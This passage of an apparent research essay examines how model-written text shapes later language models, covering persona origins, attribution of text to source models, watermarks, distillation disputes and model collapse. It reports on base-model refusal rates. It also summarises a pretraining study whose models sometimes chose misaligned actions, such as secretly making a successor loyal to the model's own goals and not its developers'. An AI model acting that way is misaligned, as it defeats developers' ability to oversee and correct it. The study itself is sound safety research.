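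The team then pushed two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the axes taken from their chat versions and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". With the push, the completions described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. After "I would describe myself as", the models used more words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues concluded that the assistant persona comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

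So a new assistant may be patient and polite because its corpus contains text by many patient, polite people. Two assistants that share these traits could have got them separately from human text, without either being an ancestor of the other. However, the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from chatbots. Google and Meta trained both base models after ChatGPT's release, so some of the therapist-like speakers in their training text could have been chatbots. Repeating the experiment on a base model whose corpus predates them would help test this.

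### Refusals and other tendencies

The 2024 LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* reports that three base models refused 48 percent of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for the corresponding chat models. Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, both released after ChatGPT, often refused the way a chatbot does. LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, but in short, blunt sentences.

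The many refusals in human writing are a better explanation for why base models refuse than chatbot text alone. If chatbot text were the only cause, LLaMA 1 should have refused far less than it did. The wording that Qwen and Gemma used may still come from chatbots. For the same reply, the slope could then be low for whether the model refuses and higher for how it words the refusal.

Three models are too few to settle this, especially as they also differ in size and general ability. The scoring counted replies as refusals if they opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so it may have missed refusals that sounded less like a chatbot's. A commenter reported that Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, refused only 13 percent of harmful requests. Models trained without chatbot text therefore vary a good deal in how often they refuse.

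A cleaner test would change only the date of the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists models whose pretraining text ends between 1875 and 1930 and so contains no chatbot text. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" for talkie, with the same architecture and amount of computation but trained on web text. The two models scored similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The modern one scored higher on knowledge questions, though the gap roughly halved when the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

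Comparing this pair can't isolate the effect of chatbots, because the two corpora also differ by about ninety years of other writing. Scanning errors in old books also slow talkie's learning. Some later text got through the filters, since talkie can give details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Models with yearly training cutoffs come closer. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions ChronoGPT, a series with a checkpoint for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to test forecasts with models that haven't trained on the outcomes. Researchers could run the same tests for refusals and self-description on the checkpoints from before and after late 2022. A sudden change would still have two possible causes, because people began writing much more about chatbots at the same time as chatbots began writing much of the web.

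Pretraining experiments can separate causes like these by controlling which documents a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They then prompted each model to act as an AI assistant and gave it a choice between an aligned action, which respects its developers' intentions, and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

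| Training text | Questions matched to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents showing misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents showing aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Existing models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Olmo 3, wrote the added documents, so model-written text can change how a new model behaves even at one percent of the corpus. However, the new models took over the behaviour of the AI characters in the documents. The same group of models wrote both sets of documents, and the sets had opposite effects, so a survey of how the parent models behave would not have predicted the result. Anyone estimating the pool mean for such a trait therefore needs to measure it in the text.

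A developer could remove documents like these by filtering out their subject matter. Such a filter would miss any traits that pass through text with no visible connection to them, an effect researchers call *subliminal learning*. How much this matters for diffuse ancestry depends on whether the parent and the child must share a base model. If they must, hidden signals could pass between fine-tunes of the same model but would have little effect on unrelated models that train on the same web pages. Otherwise, a trait could spread through the whole model population without showing up in any count of phrases or topics. The experiment by Tice and colleagues doesn't test for subliminal learning, because its documents describe the behaviour openly.

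### Whether the slope is constant

A single slope is a good summary only if equal changes in the pool produce equal changes in the child. The results of Tice and colleagues don't fit this assumption.

To see why, suppose that the model averages over all the text that determines how it expects an AI to act, and that the added documents make up a share w of that text. Adding documents in which every AI is misaligned should then raise the rate of misaligned choices from 45 percent to 45 + 55w percent, and adding documents in which every AI is aligned should lower it to 45 − 45w percent. The observed rise to 51 percent gives w = 0.11, but the observed fall to 9 percent gives w = 0.80. Both sets of documents were about one percent of the tokens, so w should have been the same for both. The team trained only one model of each kind, so chance could explain part of this sevenfold difference, but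 probably not all of it.

After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one, even though those documents had made it behave worse before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

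The effect per token also depends on when the text appears in training. Adding documents about aligned AIs only in midtraining, the last 10 percent of base training, gave most of the benefit. Model-written web pages are spread across pretraining, so they may have less effect per token than these experiments suggest.

The number of documents from the pool may matter more than their share of the corpus. If a developer doubles a corpus by adding human text and keeps the same pages from the pool, the pool's share halves. Its influence also halves if the share determines what the model learns, but stays the same if the number of documents does. Some behaviours may also require a minimum number of examples. Adding examples would then have almost no effect until the corpus contained enough of them, then a large effect, and then little effect once the model had learned the behaviour.

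The trivia results in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* are compatible with either view, because within a single corpus, a fact that appears in more documents also has a larger share. Measuring the amount of text is also complicated, because the training format affects how many tokens the model learns from. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares two datasets with similar content about compassion, one made of full documents and the other of questions and answers. The documents gave the model 5.12 million relevant tokens to learn from, while the questions and answers gave only 0.19 million because that kind of training uses just the answers.

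Multiplying Šekrst's rates by the sizes of the corpora gives a rough estimate of 730 occurrences of "as an AI language model" in Dolma and 1,700 in the example conversations. These numbers are fairly close, yet only the example conversations made "feelings" a likely way to complete the sentence, so the number of occurrences alone can't explain the difference. The phrase could have had more effect in the conversations because it was much denser there, came at the end of training, or appeared in the assistant's own replies.

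A reasonable first guess is that a model picks up phrases and habits of style in proportion to how often they appear in its training text, because a base model has to match how often people and chatbots use them in order to predict text well. Proportion is a worse guide to rare facts and to behaviours that appear only in unusual situations. If one model writes a thousand pages on a subject that nobody else writes about, those pages are nearly all of the evidence on it, however large the rest of the corpus is. An earlier model that wrote only a tiny share of the text could therefore pass on such a trait while barely changing the average across the whole pool.

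## Whether the source models can be identified

Filling in one row of the lineage map would require knowing which model wrote each text, what share of the corpus each model wrote, and how much each model influenced the trained model. Knowing one of these isn't enough to determine the others. A classifier that attributes one text in five to the wrong model can still estimate the shares of a whole corpus correctly, and even exact shares wouldn't show what the trained model learned from each source.

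### Which model wrote a text

Chatbots have become good at recognising text written by the largest AI companies' models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and op-eds from the same 75 prompts. They showed the 2,542 texts, one at a time, to five chatbots and asked which model had written each. The chatbots couldn't search the web and had no list of candidates. The table shows how often the chatbots were right.

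| Chatbot | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Even the best models rarely named the exact model that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 was correct for 64 percent of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead, probably because its training data contained little text from the newer ones.

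The wrong answers often named Anthropic or OpenAI. Fable 5.2 credited these two companies with most of the texts from xAI and MiniMax and about half of those from Zhipu. It was right only 51 percent of the time when it named Anthropic and 39 percent of the time when it named OpenAI. The three most accurate chatbots each attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to Claude.

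Researchers can also train software to identify which model family wrote a text. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, made five versions of a small open model, each with a few extra weights trained to predict text from one family (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama). Their method, ATLAS, computes the probability each version assigns to every token of a new text and picks the family whose version predicts the text best overall. It caps each token's influence so that a single odd word can't decide the result.

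ATLAS identified the source model correctly 99.7 percent of the time on familiar kinds of text from familiar model versions. Its accuracy was 98.0 percent on new kinds of text, 84.3 percent on new model versions, and 74.3 percent when both were new, compared with 65.3 percent for the next best method. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The texts were only 90 to 220 words long, so short texts are not necessarily a problem.

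Most web pages are probably harder to attribute than the texts in either study, because people edit a chatbot's draft, ask for a particular tone, or paste a few generated paragraphs into their own writing. In these tests, ATLAS also assigned every text to one of its five model families, so it would have misattributed a page written by Kimi.

### What share of a corpus each model wrote

Mistakes about which model wrote a single text matter less if the goal is only to estimate how much each model wrote, a task researchers call *quantification*. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants to know what proportion of tweets are negative and doesn't care about any particular tweet.

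Suppose models A and B wrote a corpus between them. A classifier labels 90 percent of A's texts as A's, but also 30 percent of B's. If A's share of the corpus is s, the fraction labelled as A's is 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s). If the classifier labels 60 percent of the corpus as A's, then

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.6

and s is 0.5. A wrote half the corpus, and we can work this out even though the classifier mislabelled a fifth of the texts. This is the same correction as for AI detectors, with model B in the place of human writers.

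The correction can make a large difference. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each wrote about 12 percent of the texts in the experiment by Desai and colleagues. Counting Fable 5.2's answers without the correction would put Anthropic's share at about 23 percent and OpenAI's at about 30 percent.

With more than two sources, there is one equation for each label:

f_i = Σ_j M_ij s_j

Here f_i is the fraction of the corpus that the classifier attributes to source i, M_ij is the fraction of source j's texts that it attributes to source i, and s_j is the share of the corpus that source j wrote. Human writers can count as one of the sources. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that one can solve these equations for the shares without knowing how the classifier works, if the matrix M is invertible.

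If two models write alike, the estimate of each one's share becomes very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a classifier labels 99 percent of Claude's texts as Claude's, but also 95 percent of Kimi K3's. These numbers are invented, though not far from what Desai and colleagues found. If the classifier labels 97 percent of a corpus by these two models as Claude's, Claude wrote half of it, but if it labels 96 percent, Claude wrote only a quarter. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the variance of the estimate is divided by the square of the gap between the two rates. Halving the gap therefore doubles the margin of error.

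A better classifier might widen the gap between Claude and Kimi K3, but no classifier can separate two models whose texts have the same distribution. The shares are also impossible to recover if one model writes like a mixture of others. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives the formal condition that the sources' text distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the rest. Suppose model C trained on equal amounts of text from models A and B, and half of its texts now look like A's and half like B's. A corpus that C wrote alone would be indistinguishable from one that A and B wrote in equal parts. Real models don't reproduce their training text this faithfully, but the closer a model comes to doing so, the harder it is to estimate its share.

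The method also needs accurate error rates. In the example with A and B, suppose the classifier labels 40 percent of B's texts as A's instead of 30. Then the same observation, 60 percent labelled as A's, means A wrote 40 percent of the corpus. If the rate is 50 percent, A wrote only 25 percent. The problem is worse for a model that wrote very little. If a model wrote 1 percent of a corpus, and the classifier correctly labels 90 percent of its texts but also wrongly attributes 2 percent of all other texts to it, most of the texts attributed to it will come from other sources. Mistaking that 2 percent for 1.5 would raise the model's estimated share from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

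To measure error rates, researchers need texts by known authors that resemble the corpus. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* produced such texts for peer reviews by giving a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive. It estimated the distributions of AI and human text from these generated reviews and a set of older human reviews. It then found the mix of the two distributions that best explained a new set of reviews, without classifying individual reviews. The same approach could work with a separate distribution for each model.

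For web pages, though, nobody knows what prompts people used or how much they edited the answers. New versions of models also keep appearing, and the ATLAS results show how much error rates can change with the version and the kind of text. If a model is missing from the list of sources, its pages will wrongly count towards whichever models it resembles. It may still be possible to estimate roughly how much of a recent crawl came from each of a few large model families.

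### Kimi K3 and Claude

Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to establish how much one model derives from another. In July, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. The same day, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers were pointing to a lack of evidence.

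Some of Kimi K3's responses identified it as Claude, which is one piece of evidence about its source models. The LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that this happened in 4 of 10 runs on July 17, when nothing in the prompt suggested it. Three days later it happened in none of 40 runs, so Moonshot had probably changed how it served the model.

The name a model gives itself is weak evidence of its ancestry. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. Pretraining text can explain such answers, as it can for the Llama base model that named OpenAI as its maker. *Who do LLMs self identify as* suggests that the name a model learns can depend on the language. A model can even learn a name from text that doesn't contain it. In *Model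 self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers fine-tuned open models on answers that teachers such as GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 gave to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every answer that mentioned a model or a lab. The fine-tuned models still often identified themselves as GPT or Claude.

The stylistic evidence is stronger. Desai and colleagues considered whether the chatbots said "Claude" only because they didn't recognise Kimi K3. That seems to be what happened with an earlier model, Kimi K2. Opus 5.5 attributed 88 percent of K2's texts to Claude but found few of Claude's distinctive traits in them. The chatbots noted many more of those traits, including dry wit, in K3's texts. Fable 5.2 also attributed 77 percent of the texts by Kimi K2.6, the release just before K3, to Moonshot, but none of K3's. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

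The LessWrong experiment, however, found differences between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3. Sonnet introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of its responses, and Kimi did so in 11 percent. Kimi used em dashes in 95 percent of responses, close to GPT-5.2's 92 percent, while Sonnet used none. These were short replies to questions that encouraged lying, so they don't contradict the results for stories and op-eds, but they suggest that Kimi K3 isn't simply a copy of Claude.

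How similar two models seem also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, and it classified 85 percent of Kimi K2.6's texts as closest to Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most of the same model's texts to Moonshot. Both results can be right, because a text can be closer to Claude's style than to GPT's or Gemini's and still be recognisably Kimi's. ATLAS identified the teacher of all six distilled models whose teachers were public, assigning 63 to 94 percent of each model's texts to the right family. So it can find a teacher that is included in the comparison, but if nobody knows whether a model had a teacher, a high score shows only resemblance.

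Records provide the most direct evidence of which models were sources. In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts to pass its own users' requests to Claude, including nearly 300,000 requests in one case, and had trained Kimi on the answers, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. China's commerce ministry had earlier dismissed such accusations as having no factual or legal basis. If Anthropic is right, Claude can be identified as a source for Kimi because both companies have logs of what happened. Style alone can't distinguish this from training on Claude's text in a web crawl, but the sudden change between K2.6 and K3 fits deliberate training better, since the makeup of the web changes gradually.

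It is also hard to find models to serve as clean controls. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. When a model has several teachers, even a method that identifies them may reveal little about how much each contributed. The method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) could to some extent identify which of two candidates had taught a student to reason, but the paper claims only partial success at measuring one teacher's contribution when there were several.

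### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can make its model's text easier to trace with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

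A model that trains on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's preference for certain "green" tokens, a property that *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls radioactivity. To test for it, the owner of the watermark key feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and records the model's most likely next token at each point, leaving out tokens it could have copied from earlier in the text. If half the vocabulary is green, about half of an unrelated model's predictions should be green, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of getting more by chance.

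The traces can be strong after fine-tuning. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model, the student, on 40,000 passages written by a watermarked model. A detector then flagged about 80 percent of the student's texts, compared with at most 1.4 percent for students of an unmarked teacher. The traces can also survive later training. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples weakened the evidence, but the probability of getting such a result by chance was still only 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶. Watermarks needn't make text less useful for training. *TextSeal* (2026) found that students improved at mathematics about as much with watermarked examples as with unmarked ones.

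Web text is a much harder case, because any one model wrote only a small part of the corpus. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists the watermarked share of the training tokens among the factors that determine whether the test works. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) reports that watermarked text added during pretraining was clearly detectable only in models trained from scratch and exposed to more of that text. Tests based on *loss*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, worked almost perfectly even at the lowest exposure. But these tests need the exact documents, and they show only whether the model trained on them, not who wrote them.

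A positive watermark test shows that some of the marked text, or something derived from it, reached the new model, but it doesn't give an ancestry weight. The descent may also be indirect, since the student models in *WoE Wrote It?* produced watermarked text themselves and could have passed the mark on to a third model. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) also warns of false positives. Unless the watermark works token by token, a model that wasn't trained on the marked text but writes like the marked model can also favour green tokens.

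The biggest limitation is that the developer has to add the watermark in advance. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that watermarks don't help with outputs collected before they were added. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* found that, without a watermark, training on another model's text was difficult to detect in the most realistic scenarios.

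### Tracing an output to training documents

*Training-data attribution* starts from the trained model and asks which documents made it produce a particular output. The obvious way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents. As *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains, most methods instead estimate the effect with *influence functions*:

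influence of document d on output q ≈ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

The gradient g_d describes how the loss on document d changes as each model weight changes, and g_q does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. If the score is positive, counting document d slightly more heavily in training should make the output more probable.

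If we knew which model had written each document, we could add up the scores for each source and get something like an ancestry weight for that output. We would need a separate calculation for each trait, because a model might get its phrasing mostly from one ancestor and its mistakes about chemistry from another. We would also need the new model's weights and its entire corpus, which usually only its developer has (Olmo 3 is an exception).

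The scores are not yet very reliable. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data and found that high-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always have the property researchers were looking for. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed data or changed its weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an ordinary keyword search does better than these methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. It also found that the methods do worse when a corpus contains redundant documents. This is a problem for chatbot-written web pages, since many of them repeat the same material.

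*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could try several attribution methods and report only the one that supports their claim. A company accused of training on a rival's text would have an obvious reason to choose selectively.

### Family trees from outputs and weights

Researchers can also infer how models are related without seeing their training data. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method from genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and the token a model produces next as an allele, one of the gene's possible forms. Models that often continue the same prompts in the same way count as close relatives, and the resulting family trees recover known model families.

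*LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree of 305 models from their behaviour using neighbour-joining, which takes the distances between all pairs of models and looks for the tree with the smallest total branch length. Models from the same family ended up close together, and the tree also suggested some undocumented relationships.

Neighbour-joining is a poor fit for diffuse ancestry because it always produces a tree. A model that descends from twenty others through the web still gets a single place on one branch. Two models can also end up close together because they trained on similar crawls, even if neither is an ancestor of the other. The distances also don't show which model descends from which, so *LLM DNA* had to guess the root by taking the midpoint of the longest path through the tree.

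Comparing weights is more reliable for finding fine-tunes, because their weights usually stay close to those of the original model. But a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, and it can learn a great deal from other models' text without its weights resembling theirs.

### What better records could recover

Most model-written web pages can't be traced to a particular model, but only because of how people keep records now. When a chatbot writes an answer, the company that runs it can record which model wrote it. If companies kept searchable logs, or gave every model its own watermark, they could match many web pages to the model that wrote them. This would raise privacy concerns, but it is technically possible for much of the text that commercial chatbots write.

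Logs and watermarks would still leave some gaps. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer without a log or watermark, and heavy editing can remove a watermark. Nobody can add watermarks to pages already in old crawls. For those pages, the best available answer is a statistical estimate, which will be better for large model families than for particular versions.

Even complete records of authorship wouldn't fully determine the weights in the lineage map. Suppose models A and B each wrote thousands of pages that repeat the same false claim, and a new model learned the claim from them. Retraining the new model without A's pages might change nothing, because B's would be enough, and vice versa. Only removing both sets of pages would get rid of the claim. By this measure, each model's contribution would be zero, although together they were responsible for all of it. We could give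 each of them half the credit, but that would be a convention, not a finding from the records.

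## Recursive training in a single line of models

Most research on *model collapse*, the loss of quality or diversity from repeated training on model output, follows a single line of models. The first model trains on human data, and each later one trains at least partly on its predecessors' output. The researchers know which model wrote each generated text, so the ancestry is not diffuse. This setup therefore shows the effects of recursive training separately from those of other developers' models.

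### Why variation shrinks

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. It starts with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), whose variance σ² measures how spread out it is. The mean and variance of n numbers drawn from this curve define a second curve, n numbers drawn from the second curve define a third in the same way, and so on. Each new curve is a "model" trained only on the output of the one before.

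The variance of a distribution is half the average squared difference between two independent draws from it. For a sample of n numbers, we can calculate the variance by pairing every number with every number, itself included, which makes n² pairs. In n of those pairs, a fraction 1/n of the total, the two numbers are the same draw and the difference is zero. The other pairs differ by as much as two independent draws do, on average. The expected variance after t generations is therefore

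E(σ²_t) = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ²_0

With n = 100, each generation loses 1 percent of the variance on average, and about 37 percent is left after 100 generations.

Population geneticists use the same kind of formula for *genetic drift*, the random change in gene frequencies in a finite population. Suppose N animals each carry two copies of a gene. Ignoring mutation, two copies picked at random from the next generation come from the same parental copy, and so are identical, with probability 1/(2N). The expected chance that two copies differ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/(2N) each generation. In both cases variation disappears by chance, without anything favouring one variant over another.

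A typical line loses more variance than the average suggests. In the Gaussian example, the median line has only about 13 percent of its original variance left, while the average is 37 percent because a few lines keep or gain a lot of variance.

The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance, keeps the expected variance constant across generations. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because a quantity can shrink over time even if its average stays constant. For example, if a quantity rises or falls by 50 percent each generation with equal chance, its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75 percent of where it started.

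Rare words and facts disappear first. If a phrase appears in a fraction q of documents, a sample of n documents will lack it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a phrase that appears in one of every n documents, that probability is about 37 percent. If a line of models trains only on its own output and loses a phrase completely, later samples can't bring it back. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives an example from machine translation, where the French feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared under iterative training.

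Training corpora are so large that this drift should be very slow for common material. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculated that the time to total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing it begin. Rare material could disappear much sooner, because if only 100 pages cover a subject, the relevant sample size is closer to 100 than to the size of the corpus.

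Shumailov and colleagues point out two sources of error besides drift. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit. More data doesn't remove either problem.

### Collapse in a small language model

The *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues also contains the best-known experiment on language models. The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next generation on this dataset and repeated the process, running each experiment five times.

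They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Later generations that saw none of the original data performed worse, by what the paper ambiguously calls "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Schaeffer and colleagues, looking at the results in an earlier version of the paper, described perplexity as levelling off 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the degradation was minor.

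The text sometimes got much worse than one would expect from these figures. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more of the sequences that were likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

Drift alone probably didn't cause this, because the way the team generated text had an effect closer to genetic selection than to drift. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so each generation's dataset overrepresented common phrasing from the start.

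Even the runs without original training data had some human ancestry. OPT-125m had learned from human text before the experiment began, and the models were prompted with blocks of text from the original articles. Human-written prompts can hide some of the damage. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, ran a similar experiment that kept these prompts in the training documents, and found that collapse was more pronounced when the prompts were shorter.

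### Replacing, accumulating and subsampling

Shumailov's first setting is an example of the *replace* regime, in which each generation trains only on output from the one before. In the *accumulate* regime, new output joins the original data and everything earlier generations wrote, and the next model trains on all of it. Under *accumulate and subsample*, the collection grows in the same way, but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample from it.

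These regimes lead to very different ancestries. The table shows the ancestry of generation 100 in the Gaussian example under each regime, if each generation adds 100 numbers.

| Regime | Training data | Earlier models that wrote some of it | Expected variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 100 numbers from generation 99 | 1 | 37% |
| Accumulate | All 10,000 numbers, including the 100 original ones | 99 | 98% |
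| Accumulate and subsample | 100 of those 10,000 numbers | About 63 | 97% |

If each generation's training data replace the previous generation's, a model has one parent and no new human data. Its row in the lineage map has a single 1, and it cannot recover anything its parent lost. If the data accumulate instead, every earlier generation is a parent, each with an ancestry weight of 1/99 in this example, and the original human data remain available.

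The same pair-counting argument explains why accumulation preserves so much variance. In generation t, the newest batch makes up 1/t of the data, so 1/t² of all pairs have both numbers in that batch, and 1/n of those pairs are the same draw twice. Generation t therefore loses 1/(n × t²) of the variance. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total loss stays below π²/(6n), or about 1.64/n, over any number of generations. Subsampling loses slightly more because each model learns from a smaller sample, but its losses also level off.

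Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same series in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs. The first model fits T real data points. Each later model fits points whose answers come from an earlier model, plus random noise of variance σ². Under replacement, the expected test error after t generations is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × t

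which grows without limit. Under accumulation, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds π²/6 times the first model's error. At generation 100, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation.

Part of this difference could come from the amount of data, since the hundredth model has 100 times as much under accumulation. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which the dataset grows at the same rate but comes entirely from the latest model. The error then grows more slowly, in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which reaches about 5.2 at generation 100, but it still has no upper limit. Accumulation therefore stops the growth by keeping the old data, not just by providing more data.

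The regression also shows that an ancestor's influence can differ greatly from its share of the training data. The hundredth model trains on equal amounts of data from every batch, but noise from the first batch, which is the real data, affects it at full strength, noise from the second at half strength, and noise from the hundredth at one hundredth. Earlier batches have more influence because they also shaped the models that wrote the later ones, and a lineage map of direct parents would not show this.

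Gerstgrasser and colleagues used regression to explain their results from experiments with larger models. In one of these experiments, they trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. The numbers in this table are losses on held-out stories, so lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
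| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Accumulation slightly improved the models, perhaps because later generations had more data and more training steps. When the team gave GPT-2's replacement runs equally large synthetic datasets, the loss still rose to 2.18. Replacement was much more harmful when the models generated text at a lower temperature, which makes them choose probable words more often. At a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, GPT-2's loss rose to 5.82 by the fourth generation.

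This is good evidence that accumulation prevents runaway error, but weaker evidence that it preserves rare material. In the regression, only the answers are synthetic while the inputs stay real, so rare inputs can't disappear. In an experiment with images of faces, the accumulating models still got slowly worse and stopped generating details like glasses. TinyStories, the "real" data for the language models, was also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it.

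In practice, developers probably come closest to accumulating data and subsampling it. Vu and colleagues found that, while developers still published the details, successive versions of Llama, GPT and Phi reused some earlier training data and added new web text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, test error seems to stabilise in this regime, although nobody had proved it when they wrote.

### Can one percent of synthetic data do harm?

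Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero, and that even 1 percent can be enough to cause it. This conclusion seems to be the opposite of Gerstgrasser's.

They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic data follow a slightly different relationship between inputs and answers. With enough data, the ordinary sources of error disappear and the test error approaches

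p² × D

where p is the synthetic share and D is the error that would remain if all the data were synthetic. The fitted relationship lies a fraction p of the way from the real one to the synthetic one, much as a base model's use of a phrase moves towards the pool's in proportion to α. The test error squares that shift.

So beyond a certain point, collecting more of the same mixture stops reducing the error, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by collapse. But the remaining error can be very small. With 1 percent synthetic data it is one ten-thousandth of D, and with 10 percent it is one hundredth. A developer would notice it only once other errors were about as small.

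Their definition of synthetic data is also very broad. It covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so an outdated encyclopedia written by people would count, while model-written text with the same distribution as the test data would do no harm.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether a model gets much worse than the first in its line. But the hundredth model in their accumulating line has 100 times as much data as the first, and if all of it were real, its error would be less than one hundredth of the first model's. With accumulated synthetic data, its error is 1.63 times the first model's. Accumulation keeps later models from getting much worse, but it can still lose nearly all the benefit of collecting more data.

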